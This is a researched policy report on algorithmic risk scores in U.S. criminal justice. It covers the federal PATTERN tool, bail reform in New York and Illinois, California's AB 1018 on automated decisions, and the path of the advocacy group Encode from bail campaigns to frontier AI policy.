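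Suppose a medium or high rating had been as reliable for Black men as for white men, and the tool had still missed the same share of Black men who reoffended. By Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rate for Black men would then have been roughly 31 percent instead of 41. A better-calibrated tool might therefore close nearly half of the gap, but much of the rest would remain because rearrest rates are unequal.

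The general scale overpredicted reoffending by Black men, relative to white men, by about 2 percent for those released in fiscal 2016, 3 percent in 2017 and more than 6 percent in 2019. For Black women, the figure rose from 6.9 percent in 2018 to 7.9 percent in 2019. The gap for Hispanic men narrowed slightly, to just over 4 percent. For Native American men, the scale instead underpredicted reoffending, by about 12.5 percent.

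The tool is harder to fix because its violence scale underpredicts violent rearrests among Black men by nearly 5 percent. Fixing both scales would lower Black men's general scores and raise their violence scores. Since the bureau uses the higher of the two risk levels, the corrections could partly cancel out.

The First Step Act requires the Justice Department to reduce racial disparities "to the greatest extent possible". When it announced version 1.3 of PATTERN, the department acknowledged that the new formula would "neither exacerbate nor solve" the racial bias (Connecticut Public, 2022). The National Institute of Justice credits the change in cut points with reducing the tool's racial impact. The Bureau of Prisons is also working with the University of California, Berkeley, on data that would let PATTERN predict new convictions instead of arrests, a change Pennsylvania had made to its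 sentencing tool. In January 2026, GAO reported that it was too soon to tell whether the data would be usable.

The 2024 review also could not show how PATTERN performs in use, because everyone it covered had left prison before the tool went into service. The reviewers calculated scores from old records instead. They expected the next review to include the first people who had received a score in prison and might have been released early as a result.

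As of January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, included no such review. GAO nonetheless concluded that the department had met its duty to validate the tool every year. The Bureau still uses PATTERN under *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), a policy it issued in May.

### What the deadline changed

The developers tested PATTERN before its launch on people released in fiscal 2014 and 2015, and it predicted well. The deadline pushed independent checking until after the launch, and the bureau had been scoring prisoners for seven months before the institute hired outside reviewers. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023), the first external validation in a journal, came three years after the launch, and two of its three authors were reviewers the institute had hired. The department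 did not publish a validation of the needs assessment, the other half of the system, until September 2024. That validation showed that some of the assessments did not measure what they were supposed to.

The same law also helped expose the errors by requiring an annual public review that included a check for racial bias. It gave critics a reason to seek repairs to PATTERN rather than its abolition, because prisoners on whose behalf they campaigned could lose the extra credits without a working score. The ACLU pointed out the tool's technical and human errors in a public comment to the department. Critics complained that these flaws kept prisoners from benefiting fully from the credits, but they also saw the flaws as evidence of a deeper problem with risk scores. Opponents of California's bail law had less to lose from repeal, since many of them expected the law to put more people in jail.

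That pressure may now weaken because the requirement that the department send Congress an annual report on the act expired in 2025. GAO has asked Congress to consider extending the requirement.

One reasonable defense of the deadline is that waiting for a fully checked tool would have delayed releases. *First Step Act* (Bhati 2024), an analysis for the Council on Criminal Justice, cites federal data showing that 44,673 people left prison under the act between 2020 and January 2024. Some of them may not have been released because of a low score, but a delay of two or three years would have kept some of them in prison longer. For a prisoner close to release, credits based on a flawed score could be much better than no credits.

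Some of the act's benefits did not depend on a risk score. The Department of Justice announced about 3,100 releases on the day it published PATTERN, six months before the bureau scored anyone. By that day, about 1,691 people had also received shorter sentences under another part of the act. Congress could have let all eligible prisoners earn credits at a single rate until outsiders had checked the tool, but the bill might then have lost conservative votes. The Heritage Foundation later warned the department not to use PATTERN to shrink the prison population at the expense of public safety.

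Many prisoners have still had to wait because the bureau has been slow to apply the credits they earned. In *Actions Needed to Better Achieve Financial and Other Benefits of Moving Individuals* (2026), GAO reviewed 29,934 people and found that the bureau had not applied all the earned time toward halfway houses and home confinement for 21,190 of them.

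## Illinois and New York: limiting or ending money bail without a required score

After Congress required a risk score for federal prisoners, New York and Illinois rewrote their bail laws without requiring one. New York's 2019 law barred money bail for most lesser charges, and Illinois's Pretrial Fairness Act of 2021 abolished it. Both laws met opposition even without the required score that California's law had, which suggests that required algorithms were not the main cause of the backlash against bail reform. New York's legislature amended its law three times within four years of its taking effect. Illinois's law faced lawsuits and attacks in election campaigns before it took effect, though its original coalition still defends it.

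### Deciding by charge and hearing

New York had considered using a score. In January 2017, Governor Andrew Cuomo planned to let judges use "validated risk assessment", according to Route Fifty's *NY to try algorithm-driven pretrial risk assessments* (2017). That November, in The Bronx Defenders' *Bail Reform Letter to Governor Cuomo* (2017), community and advocacy groups objected that the tools would wrongly label a larger share of people of color as high risk.

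New York's law, passed on April 1, 2019, sorted cases by charge. Ropac and Rempel (2023), in *Does New York's Bail Reform Law Impact Recidivism?*, explain that from January 2020 judges could no longer set bail or jail people before trial in the vast majority of misdemeanor and nonviolent felony cases. In those cases, judges could release the person outright or with conditions such as supervision. Bail remained possible for almost all violent felonies, but New York judges may base the decision only on the risk of flight, not on danger to the public.

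Illinois presumes that every defendant will be released before trial. To detain someone, the prosecutor must file a petition, usually for a violent felony, a felony with mandatory prison time, or domestic battery. At a hearing, the state must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no lesser restriction would be enough. The Illinois General Assembly's *Denial of pretrial release* describes the danger as a "real and present threat" based on the specific facts of the case.

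Both states allow risk scores but regulate them. The New York State Senate's *Pretrial services agencies* (2020) requires a tool's results to be "free from discrimination" based on race, sex or other protected class. Courts may use only tools that researchers regularly revalidate, and the public can request the studies and the underlying data.

The New York law doesn't define discrimination, but its focus on flight makes the standard easier to meet. The two ideas of a fair score conflict only when base rates differ between groups, and research in New York has consistently found that court attendance does not vary by race. A score that predicts only missed court dates could therefore satisfy both in principle. The 2017 letter's warning about unequal errors applies more strongly to scores that predict rearrest.

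Under the Illinois General Assembly's *725 ILCS 5/110-5*, a judge "may use a regularly validated risk assessment tool" to help set release conditions. A score can't be the sole reason for jailing someone, and defense lawyers can challenge its validity. The state defines such a tool as one that "demonstrates reduced instances" of missed court appearances or prevents crime, according to FindLaw's *Statewide risk-assessment tool*. Kentucky's definition required only valid prediction, but Illinois's, read literally, requires evidence that a tool improves outcomes.

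### The same defendant under both laws

Suppose police arrest the 30-year-old from the earlier examples for shoplifting, a misdemeanor. The person has another charge pending and missed one court date in the past two years.

In New York, whether a judge can set bail for a new theft charge depends on the charge already pending. If the pending charge is drug possession, the judge can't set bail. If it is also theft, the current text of the New York State Senate's *Securing order; when required; alternatives available; standard to be applied* allows bail, because both charges involve harm to a person or property. The prosecutor must show reasonable cause to believe that the defendant committed both. If the new theft was negligible and not part of other criminal activity, the judge must still release the defendant. The judge can't order jail without bail for a misdemeanor, but a defendant who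 can't pay bail will stay in jail.

In Illinois, the prosecutor can't seek detention for shoplifting. But if the new and pending charges are each a felony or a Class A misdemeanor (the most serious kind of misdemeanor), a judge can revoke the person's release in the earlier case after a hearing, and the person could then be held in jail until that case ends. The missed court date could also bring a sanction of up to 30 days in jail.

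Like the PSA, New York and Illinois give great weight to a pending charge, but they do so through legal rules that the defense can argue about in court. Legislators who leave out a score still have to decide which facts about a person should count.

### Three rounds of amendments in New York

The first amendments to New York's bail law took effect on July 2, 2020, six months after the law itself. They made more charges eligible for bail and added the repeat-harm rule that could apply to the hypothetical shoplifter. The second round, in May 2022, made two rarely charged gun felonies eligible for bail and clarified how the repeat-harm rule covered theft.

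Legislators openly intended the third round, in June 2023, to get judges to set bail more often. It removed the requirement that judges choose the "least restrictive" way to secure a person's return to court. The New York State Senate's *Application for securing order; rules of law and criteria controlling determination* (2022) still included that requirement.

*Bail Reform at Five Years* (Rempel, Lu and Monaghan, 2026) found that 18 percent of the people jailed before trial in 2024 had become eligible for bail through the 2020 amendments, and only 0.1 percent through the 2022 amendments. After the 2023 change, judges set bail or ordered jail slightly less often. The new wording still required judges to use the restriction "necessary" to bring someone back to court, which meant much the same as the old wording. The later amendments therefore responded to political demands for a stricter law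 without making pretrial detention more common.

### Fewer bail orders, higher bail

New York's original limits had a much larger effect than the later amendments. Based on court data from Rempel and colleagues, the table shows how often judges set bail or sent people directly to jail, and the median cash bail they set.

| Most serious charge | Bail or jail, 2019 | Bail or jail, 2024 | Median bail, 2019 | Median bail, 2024 |
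|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 14% | 4% | $500 | $2,500 |
| Nonviolent felony | 50% | 26% | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Violent felony | 69% | 50% | $10,000 | $15,000 |

Rempel and colleagues estimate that almost 90,000 fewer cases led to pretrial detention from 2020 through 2024 than if judges had kept to their 2019 practices. But the share of people who paid bail within five days fell from 36 to 19 percent, although the law required judges to consider what defendants could afford. Bail amounts also rose, which may partly reflect a more serious mix of cases, since judges had stopped setting bail in many of the less serious ones.

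Results on racial disparities were also mixed. Across all cases still eligible for bail, the gap between Black and white defendants narrowed modestly, while the gap between Hispanic and white defendants did not change. For violent felonies in New York City in 2024, judges set bail or ordered jail 10 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. In the suburbs, that gap had widened since the reform.

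New York City still uses a risk score to advise judges. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports that the score recommended release without conditions 88 percent of the time, consistently across racial groups. Judges followed that advice in only about half of nonviolent felony cases and less than a third of violent ones (Davis Vanguard, *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds*, 2025). The score was more lenient than the judges and more consistent across races, but a score used to recommend detention could have very different effects.

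### Rearrests in New York

The longest follow-up study of rearrests is *Testing the Long-Term Impact of Bail Reform Across New York State*, by the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research center at John Jay College. It compares people whom judges released after the July 2020 amendments with similar people who had faced bail or jail before the reform. In New York City, among people whose charges no longer allowed bail, 57 percent were rearrested within 50 months, compared with 66 percent of the earlier group. The share rearrested for a violent felony was also lower, at 20 percent compared with 25 percent. The researchers found no effect in the suburbs or upstate.

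The law may not account for all of the city's improvement, because the two groups went through the pandemic and changes in policing at different points in their cases. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Examining the System-Wide Effect of Eliminating Bail in New York City* handles this problem better by comparing charges for which the reform ended bail with charges that remained eligible, before and after it took effect. It found no change in rearrests. But the comparison includes many people whom judges would have released anyway, which could hide a benefit for those who would otherwise have gone to jail. A similar study of the suburbs and upstate found no overall increase in rearrests, according to Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Law Did Not Increase Crime Rates, Report Finds* (2025).

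These results don't support the claim that the law raised rearrests overall. But in the 50-month study, rearrests tended to rise among people with a recent criminal record, especially a recent arrest for a violent felony, and to fall among people with no recent record. City Journal, which publishes critics of the reform, argued that the study "resonates with what bail-reform critics have been saying all along". The finding is the best argument for considering individual risk as well as the charge. It doesn't show that a court needs an algorithm to assess that risk, since a judge can see a recent violent arrest in the file.

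### Illinois fought over its law before it began

The Coalition to End Money Bond (2021), which led the campaign for the Pretrial Fairness Act, counted more than 100 organizations that backed it. Some of them wanted the law to oppose risk scores more firmly. In *Bail Project Responds to the Passage of the Illinois Pretrial Fairness Act*, The Bail Project welcomed the end of cash bail but called the law a "missed opportunity" to oppose pretrial algorithms.

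Republicans used the act in the 2022 elections to portray Democrats as soft on crime, and prosecutors and sheriffs sued to block it, according to Capitol News Illinois. That December, legislators widened the list of charges that allowed detention. The act was due to take effect in January 2023, but the lawsuits delayed it. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld it that July by 5 votes to 2, along party lines, and on September 18 Illinois became the first state to end money bail completely.

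### What happened after September 2023

Loyola University Chicago's Center for Criminal Justice has followed the law since its start, with funding from the Justice Department, the MacArthur Foundation and Arnold Ventures, the PSA's sponsor. The Daily Herald's *What’s happened to crime rates, court-skipping since cash bail went away?* summarizes the center's first-year findings. The share of defendants still in jail three days after arrest fell from 33 percent before the change to 9 percent afterward.

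In 21 counties, the share of cases with a missed court date fell from 25.1 to 22.8 percent. For felonies that no longer allowed detention, it rose from 28.1 to 31 percent. David Olson, who co-directs the center, called these changes minimal. In April 2026 he told officials in McLean County that the statewide rate still hadn't changed much, according to WGLT's *Statewide data shows McLean County detains defendants awaiting trial at higher rates* (2026). Reported crime fell 11 percent between the first halves of 2023 and 2024, but it was falling nationally too, so the decline can't be credited to the law.

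The early drop in jailing has partly reversed. Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025) found in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* that by July 2025 the state's jails still held fewer people awaiting trial than before the law, but Cook County, which includes Chicago, held more. The total number of people in jail or under pretrial supervision had risen 17 percent. Most of the growth in supervision probably came from a new state agency offering it in counties that had never had it.

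Olson, Griffin and Stemen's *What's Driving Increases in the Cook County Jail Population?* traced the local rise to decisions by prosecutors and judges rather than to the number of serious cases. Prosecutors sought detention in about 30 percent of eligible cases in the law's first year and 44 percent by June 2025, and judges became somewhat more likely to grant it. These changes explained about 41 percent of the increase in jail admissions between the first halves of 2024 and 2025.

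Another 37 percent came from people who, like the hypothetical shoplifter, faced charges that did not allow detention at the first hearing. They were probably jailed later for missing court or picking up a new charge. Admissions for retail theft doubled, from 709 to 1,437.

Illinois counties also apply the law differently. Griffin (2024), in *Front & Center #7*, reports that prosecutors sought detention in 15 percent of eligible cases in one county and 95 percent in another. New Jersey's counties also differ widely, even though the state requires a score. Illinois did reduce one local inequality. In small rural counties, only about a third of defendants used to have a lawyer when a judge set bail, and now all have one when a judge sets conditions or considers detention.

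Illinois has less evidence on rearrests and race than New York. The Chicago Reporter found in 2026 that racial disparities persisted in Cook County's pretrial detention, particularly for gun possession charges. The Coalition to End Money Bond, an advocacy group, reports in *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) that 94 percent of people released in Cook County had no new charge for an offense against a person. That figure excludes property, drug and gun charges and has no comparison from before the law.

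Critics' figures are also inconclusive. In *Three things to know three years later*, published by Illinois Policy, Tabor and Kapoor (2026) write that among similar defendants in Cook County, more were released and more were charged with new crimes while free. New charges could have risen because more people were released, even if each released person was no more likely to offend. State agencies were supposed to publish data that could help settle the argument, but they haven't, and two organizations have sued to obtain it.

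### Backlash without a mandate

Bail reform can provoke a backlash even when judges don't have to look at a risk score, as it did in New York, where the legislature narrowed the law within months. Federal pressure has also focused on money bail. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to list places that had largely ended cash bail and told agencies to identify federal funds they could withhold from those places. The order would cover a jurisdiction whether or not its courts used risk scores.

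Leaving out the mandate may still have helped keep civil rights groups' support. The Bail Project could object to scores without opposing Illinois's whole law, because the law didn't require judges to use them. But the law also gave defendants strong protections against detention, like New Jersey's law but unlike California's Senate Bill 10. Illinois's coalition might have accepted a required score with those protections, so the coalition's survival doesn't show how much leaving out the mandate mattered.

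Illinois was also better placed to answer opponents who feared dangerous releases. Its judges could openly detain someone as a threat, whereas New York's could consider only the risk of flight. Illinois legislators dealt with some objections before the law took effect, and the court's ruling settled that it was constitutional. Crime was falling when the law began. New York's law began just before the pandemic, after nine months of preparation. With only two states to compare, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

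The argument over scores has continued under both laws. A New York State Senate bill from the 2025–26 session would require courts to complete a state-designed risk assessment that recommends release, bail or detention. In Chicago, court watchers for the Coalition to End Money Bond (2026) complain that judges ignore low scores. Advocates who had insisted that a score must never be enough to jail someone are now citing low scores as a reason to release people. The court watchers report that 80.4 percent of low-scoring people in the hearings they observed were jailed or put on electronic monitoring, but these were detention hearings, so the sample consists of people whom prosecutors wanted to hold.

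## From bail scores to general rules on automated decisions

The dispute over bail scores also drew in people who work on AI in general. The best-documented case is the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with more than 80 members, including AI companies, university labs and civil society groups. It took up the subject because California had passed Senate Bill 10, and published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* in 2019. The influence of the bail dispute on later rules for hiring, housing and lending is harder to show, because those fields had laws and scandals of their own.

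### Ten requirements for a risk score

The partnership's staff wrote the report with help from 30 to 40 member organizations. They described risk scores as "basic forms of AI", usually much simpler than a modern neural network but a good example of what can go wrong when software helps decide what happens to people. They set ten requirements for courts to address before using the tools any further, and judged them largely unmet. Six concern the predictions and how people read them:

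1. The data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict. Arrests are a poor stand-in for crimes, and missed court dates are a poor stand-in for flight.
2. Developers must measure and reduce bias. Leaving out race isn't enough, because other facts about a person can stand in for it.
3. Each risk must have its own score.
4. Judges, lawyers and defendants must be able to understand a prediction and how the tool reached it.
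5. The tool must show how uncertain it is. A "60 percent" risk could mean anything from 55 to 65 percent, or from 30 to 90 percent.
6. Everyone who uses the tool must have training in its limits.

The other four concern governance. Among other things, the partnership wanted outside reviewers to see the data and design, and wanted regular audits after a tool went into use.

The PSA meets the third requirement but fails the first, because it relies on both stand-ins. The partnership knew of no tool whose developers had corrected their data for such problems.

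An overwhelming majority of the experts the partnership consulted agreed that existing tools were not ready to help decide whether to detain someone without an individual hearing. They disagreed about whether any future tool could be. Some members objected on procedural as well as technical grounds, so greater accuracy would not have resolved their objections. The partnership was more open to using scores to release people automatically. Senate Bill 10 would have used scores for both detention and release.

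The partnership also attributed some of the controversy to people using different standards of comparison. A court can ask whether a score is perfectly fair, as fair as the available data allow, fairer than its current judges, or better than other reforms it could adopt. Most participants in the partnership's discussions preferred the last question. But the partnership accepted that officials might have to settle for comparing the score with current practice if their legislature had already required them to buy a tool. That is a drawback of mandates, because a court that must use a score may never find out whether reminders and earlier access to a lawyer would have worked better.

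The report is good evidence of what AI researchers thought in 2019, but the partnership relied on consultations and published research and did not test any tools itself. The owners of many tools had released too little information for a full assessment. The partnership also told readers not to attribute the report's conclusions to any particular member.

### The AI Bill of Rights and its other sources

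In October 2022 the Biden White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles for automated systems. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025) summarizes them, developers should test for discrimination before and after launch. People should know when a system affects them and why it produced its result, and be able to choose a human decision-maker instead where appropriate.

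Critics of bail scores had asked for similar protections, but so had people in other fields. Since the 1970s, federal credit laws have given applicants the right to learn why a lender denied them and to dispute errors in their records. A rule requiring those who use an algorithm to explain its decisions to the people affected could have come from credit as easily as from bail. So the Blueprint's similarity to the bail critics' demands doesn't show that it came from them.

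Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, drew on the Blueprint's principles for Assembly Bill 1018, according to LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*. The Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the need for the bill with two examples from other fields. Amazon had built a recruiting tool that learned from ten years of mostly male résumés and did not rate women fairly. Meta had settled federal claims that its software used race, national origin and sex to choose who saw housing ads. The bill's supporters also cited lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances, and health care software that underestimated Black patients' needs.

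Bail scores were also part of the background to AB 1018. An Assembly committee paper on the bill, available on CalMatters' page *AB 1018* (2026), cites ProPublica's COMPAS investigation along with work on mortgages, hiring, school grades, tenant screening and medical software. The Senate committee's list of comparable laws includes the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's 2024 AI law, but no bail law.

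AI research also influenced the bail debate. Researchers such as Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Cynthia Dwork were already known for work on bias and fairness when they signed open letters about pretrial tools. They brought those ideas to the bail debate, so similar ideas in later AI rules did not necessarily come from it.

### Assembly Bill 1018 as first written

Bauer-Kahan had introduced two earlier bills on automated decisions. Her 2023 bill would have required yearly assessments of automated decision systems and banned the use of any that contributed to discrimination, but it died in an Assembly committee. Her 2024 bill covered both government and business until a Senate committee limited it to private employers. KQED reported that she then withdrew it and planned to introduce a stronger version.

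She introduced Assembly Bill 1018 in February 2025. Its sponsors were TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, and SEIU California, the union that had sponsored Senate Bill 10 and supported it to the end. The bill defined an automated decision system as a computational process that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgment, a definition that fits bail scoring tools. In July 2025, the bill covered 16 kinds of decisions, one of which was pretrial release, sentencing and alternatives to incarceration.

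The bill would have required those who built or used an algorithm to test it and be accountable for the results, but it would not have required anyone to use one. Developers would have had to evaluate a new system for accuracy, reliability and likely differences in effect between groups before its first use, then at least once a year and after any major change. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor to check that they had complied.

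Any user whose system affected more than 6,000 people in three years would also have had to have an auditor assess the system's effects before 2030 and every three years afterward. A county that scored six arrested people a day would pass that threshold. Users that missed the deadline would have had to stop using the system for the decisions the bill covered, and a court could have imposed a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation.

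The bill would also have given rights to the person being scored. Suppose a county uses the PSA to score the 30-year-old from the earlier examples, but the missed court date on their record is a clerical error. Before the bail decision, the county would have had to disclose that it was using a score, which facts the score relied on, and where those facts came from. It would also have had to let the person opt out, with some exceptions. Afterward, the person could have appealed and asked for the error to be corrected. Removing the missed court date would cut the failure-to-appear total from four points to two and the new-arrest total from five to four.

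But the bill's timetable for corrections and appeals ran to 30 business days, or about six weeks. That might suit a rejected rental application, but it is far too slow for someone in jail. The bill used one procedure for very different decisions, and in bail cases only the rights that applied before the decision would have helped much.

### Who carried over from the bail fight

Nearly 60 organizations supported the bill by late August 2025, most of them unions, consumer groups, and advocates for housing, women or immigrants. Several had taken part in the bail debate or worked on criminal justice, including SEIU, the privacy group EPIC and Smart Justice California. But the list of supporters did not include the ACLU of California, the state public defenders' association, Human Rights Watch or Silicon Valley De-Bug, all of which had been prominent in the fight over Senate Bill 10. A group missing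 from the list did not necessarily oppose the bill, but not all of the bail coalition was listed in support.

Rob Bonta is one official who worked on both subjects. As a legislator, he backed Senate Bill 10 and Senate Bill 36, the 2019 law that requires public reports on bail scores. As attorney general, he recommended reforms to tenant screening in 2023, and Assembly Bill 1018 would have let his office enforce the bill's rules. This record does not show that his experience with bail changed his views on other algorithms.

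### The courts defend their scores

The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025 by 50 votes to 16. The state's courts objected as it moved through the Senate. In a letter dated August 19, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025* (2025), the Judicial Council of California asked legislators to exempt every tool the courts used.

Nonprofits, universities and state agencies make most bail scores, and the council mainly argued that they had neither the money nor a financial reason to meet the bill's requirements. One developer, the state of Virginia, had little reason to pay for yearly evaluations to satisfy California. The council warned that the courts might lose all their pretrial tools if the developers did nothing.

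In August the Judicial Council of California called the loss of pretrial tools a risk. By September its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) said the bill would remove the option to use them and leave defendants "languishing longer in jail". This overstated the bill's effect. If a developer gave a large user no documentation, the user would have taken on the developer's duties, so a big county court could have kept its tool by paying for the evaluation. The regular validations under Senate Bill 36 would have supplied part of the evidence for that evaluation.

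The council estimated that complying would cost $200 million to $300 million a year. This figure covered every tool that met the bill's definition, including those for classifying sex offenders and a website where drivers can ask for lower traffic fines. The council gave no separate estimate for bail scores. It estimated that replacing the tools with manual work would cost between $120 million and somewhat more than $200 million a year. By its own estimates, complying could cost more than giving up the tools. That supports its complaint about the burden, but it also suggests that the tools' savings might not cover the cost of checking them to the bill's standard.

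Other agencies' answers show how uncertain such estimates were. California's prison department reported that it used no automated decision systems, although it used COMPAS and several other risk tools. The state's technology department had found in May that no state agency used a high-risk system. Bauer-Kahan said she was surprised by large cost estimates for regulating systems that the state apparently hardly used.

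The warning about longer jail stays is also uncertain. Extra paperwork could delay hearings, as the council argued. But in the Dane County trial, giving judges the PSA barely changed their decisions, so taking it away might not change many either. Nobody appears to have tested what happens when a court has to stop using a score it relies on.

The council defended the tools by citing the public reports that Senate Bill 36 requires. It said these reports showed the scores were "generally accurate" at predicting new offenses and court appearances. The law had been a compromise with civil rights critics, but the courts now used its reports to argue that they needed no further regulation. In its alerts, the council did not tell senators how accuracy varied by race or whether using the scores had led judges to release more people, though the reports may well show that the tools predict adequately.

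The two sides had partly switched roles since 2018. That year the council supported a law requiring courts to use scores, and many advocates tried to limit or stop it. In 2025 advocates, led by a union that had supported the earlier law, wanted a mandate to test algorithms, and the council wanted an exemption. The courts still wanted to use the scores under rules they could manage.

### From the 2025 pause to the end of the session

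On September 12, 2025, in the last hours of that year's session, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update*, she said she wanted more time to talk with the governor's office and others affected by the bill, and called the pause "not a retreat from our responsibility to protect Californians".

The courts were among more than 70 opponents of the bill. Hospitals and the health company Kaiser Permanente argued that it would harm patient care and raise costs. TechNet, whose members include Apple, Google and OpenAI, ran video ads against it. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told LAist that she had seen more lobbyists working against this bill in its final week than against any other AI bill. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) credited the industry with helping to stop it.

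Still, covering bail scores probably made the bill harder to pass. It helped turn the courts against the bill, and the Senate's analysis included their warning of costs of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The courts might have objected anyway because of their other tools, and business opposition alone may have been enough to force a pause.

The bill returned to the Senate floor on August 21, 2026, in a much weaker form. Further amendments followed a week later.

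| | July 2025 | August 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release and sentencing | Covered | Not covered |
| Testing by developers | Before first use and every year | None |
| Independent audits | Developers and large users | None |
| New right to opt out | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Explanation after a decision | Within 5 days | Within 30 days, only if the outcome was adverse |
| Who could sue | Attorney general, local prosecutors and two state agencies | Attorney general only |

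The courts had asked for an exemption, and legislators eventually dropped pretrial release and sentencing from the bill. The final version mainly gave a right to information, correction and appeal to people who lost a job, home, loan or similar opportunity. Developers still had to give users instructions and technical information, but neither developers nor users had to find out whether a system treated groups differently.

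The Orange County Business Council called these amendments "meaningful improvements" in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), but still opposed the bill because it would add another set of state rules and expose companies to lawsuits. Bauer-Kahan had given up the testing requirements that her sponsors had put first in their case for the bill, without winning over this longtime opponent.

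On August 30 the Senate put Assembly Bill 1018 in line for a final vote. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* (2026), which lists every official action on the bill, shows none after that date. The legislature finished its work on August 31 (Brown, *California Legislation*, 2026). Bills from the two-year session could not continue into the next one, so the bill appears to have died without a Senate vote.

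### A narrower rule for employers

California adopted a rule on automated decisions in 2026, but only for the workplace. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, according to *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026). Alajaji works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which signed the 2018 statement against bail scores and welcomed the new law. She credited labor groups with championing it.

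The law bars employers from disciplining or firing someone based solely on an automated system. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). If an employer relies mainly on an automated system, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer must notify the worker and, on request, describe the data behind the decision. Employers also may not use a system to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it.

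Illinois has a similar rule for bail scores, and the Partnership on AI had recommended one in 2019. But labor groups had their own reasons to want a human decision-maker, so they may not have borrowed the idea from bail.

Bail offers some evidence about how well such a rule might work. The partnership warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, could turn a required human check into a formality. But judges in Kentucky and Pennsylvania often disregarded the tool's advice. Managers may behave differently, especially if disagreeing with the software takes extra work or the company bought it to save time. Whether the California law protects workers will depend on how often managers reject the system's output, and the law's requirement to corroborate that output doesn't by itself produce data on rejections.

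Colorado also replaced its 2024 AI law with new rules on automated decisions, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In California, legislators who had dropped mandatory audits from Assembly Bill 1018 passed two other bills on outside review that year. The California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) describes one that would create a registry of AI auditors and another that would set up voluntary outside reviews of large AI models.

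## From Proposition 25 to frontier AI bills: Encode and the fights over preemption

Encode is the most direct link between the bail fight and frontier AI law. Sneha Revanur started the group in 2020, as a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, to campaign against Proposition 25. In 2024 it co-sponsored a California bill meant to stop AI models from causing mass casualties. In 2025 it helped lead the opposition to preemption, the power of a federal law to block or cancel state laws on the same subject. Some of the civil rights groups that had opposed bail scores also opposed preemption, but for different reasons.

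### A student campaign becomes an AI group

Revanur became interested in algorithms after reading ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. Like most people, she had assumed that algorithms were objective, and she called the investigation "a rude awakening" in Drollette's *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, January 2024). When Proposition 25 reached the ballot, she thought few voters understood the risk scores and that young people had almost no part in the debate. She recruited 20 or 30 students, many from her own or neighboring schools, to phone voters and produce explanatory material.

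The students worked with the ACLU of Southern California, according to The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*. They also signed the JusticeLA coalition's statement against the measure, which Human Rights Watch published before the vote. The group was then called Encode Justice. Revanur dates its founding to the summer of 2020 but says it became a formal organization only after the November victory.

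Twenty or thirty students can't have had much effect on a measure that lost by more than two million votes. The campaign's more important result was a network of young people who wanted to keep working on AI.

Revanur told Drollette that she advised the White House on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and that Encode lobbied senators in 2022 to revive the project after it stalled. This is one traceable route from the bail fight to the Blueprint, but it is narrow, because it rests on her own account and she describes her role as representing young people's priorities, not those of bail reformers.

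### From unreliable scores to dangerous models

Revanur's *About Me*, on an early personal website, described her activism as seeking fair AI "especially within the criminal justice system". By 2023 Encode had also taken up social media and job losses. That year she helped draft an open letter from ten youth organizations that acknowledged what she called a "growing tension" between present harms and longer-term risks. By January 2024 she was warning that people could lose control of AI systems altogether.

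She explained the change in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. In 2020 she had expected society to hand more and more decisions to AI, with criminal justice as her main example, and she feared that the systems wouldn't be good enough. Now she fears that people are underestimating how capable AI will become. Friends had argued with her about this for some time without success. Daily use of ChatGPT, which was released during her first year of college, changed her mind.

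Encode exists because of the bail campaign, but it turned to frontier AI because of language models. To reach her present view, Revanur had to give up part of the case against bail scores, the assumption that AI's main danger was that it worked badly. She kept her worry about handing authority to machines.

Encode's methods changed too, as it moved toward professional lobbying. It once had 1,300 young members, but Revanur found it hard to turn the enthusiasm of unpaid students into political results. The group has also campaigned on deepfake pornography, chatbots that harm children, and the use of AI in nuclear weapons. Revanur's current biography on Encode's website doesn't mention bail and attributes the group's founding to a realization that advocacy would be crucial "as AI got more important".

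Encode's funding reflects both phases. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups, names the Omidyar Network as the initial funder in its profile *Encode Justice*. Encode's *Donate* page lists several general philanthropies, including the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Archewell Foundation, and two funders known for their work on catastrophic risk, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, but accepts it from those companies' ordinary employees.

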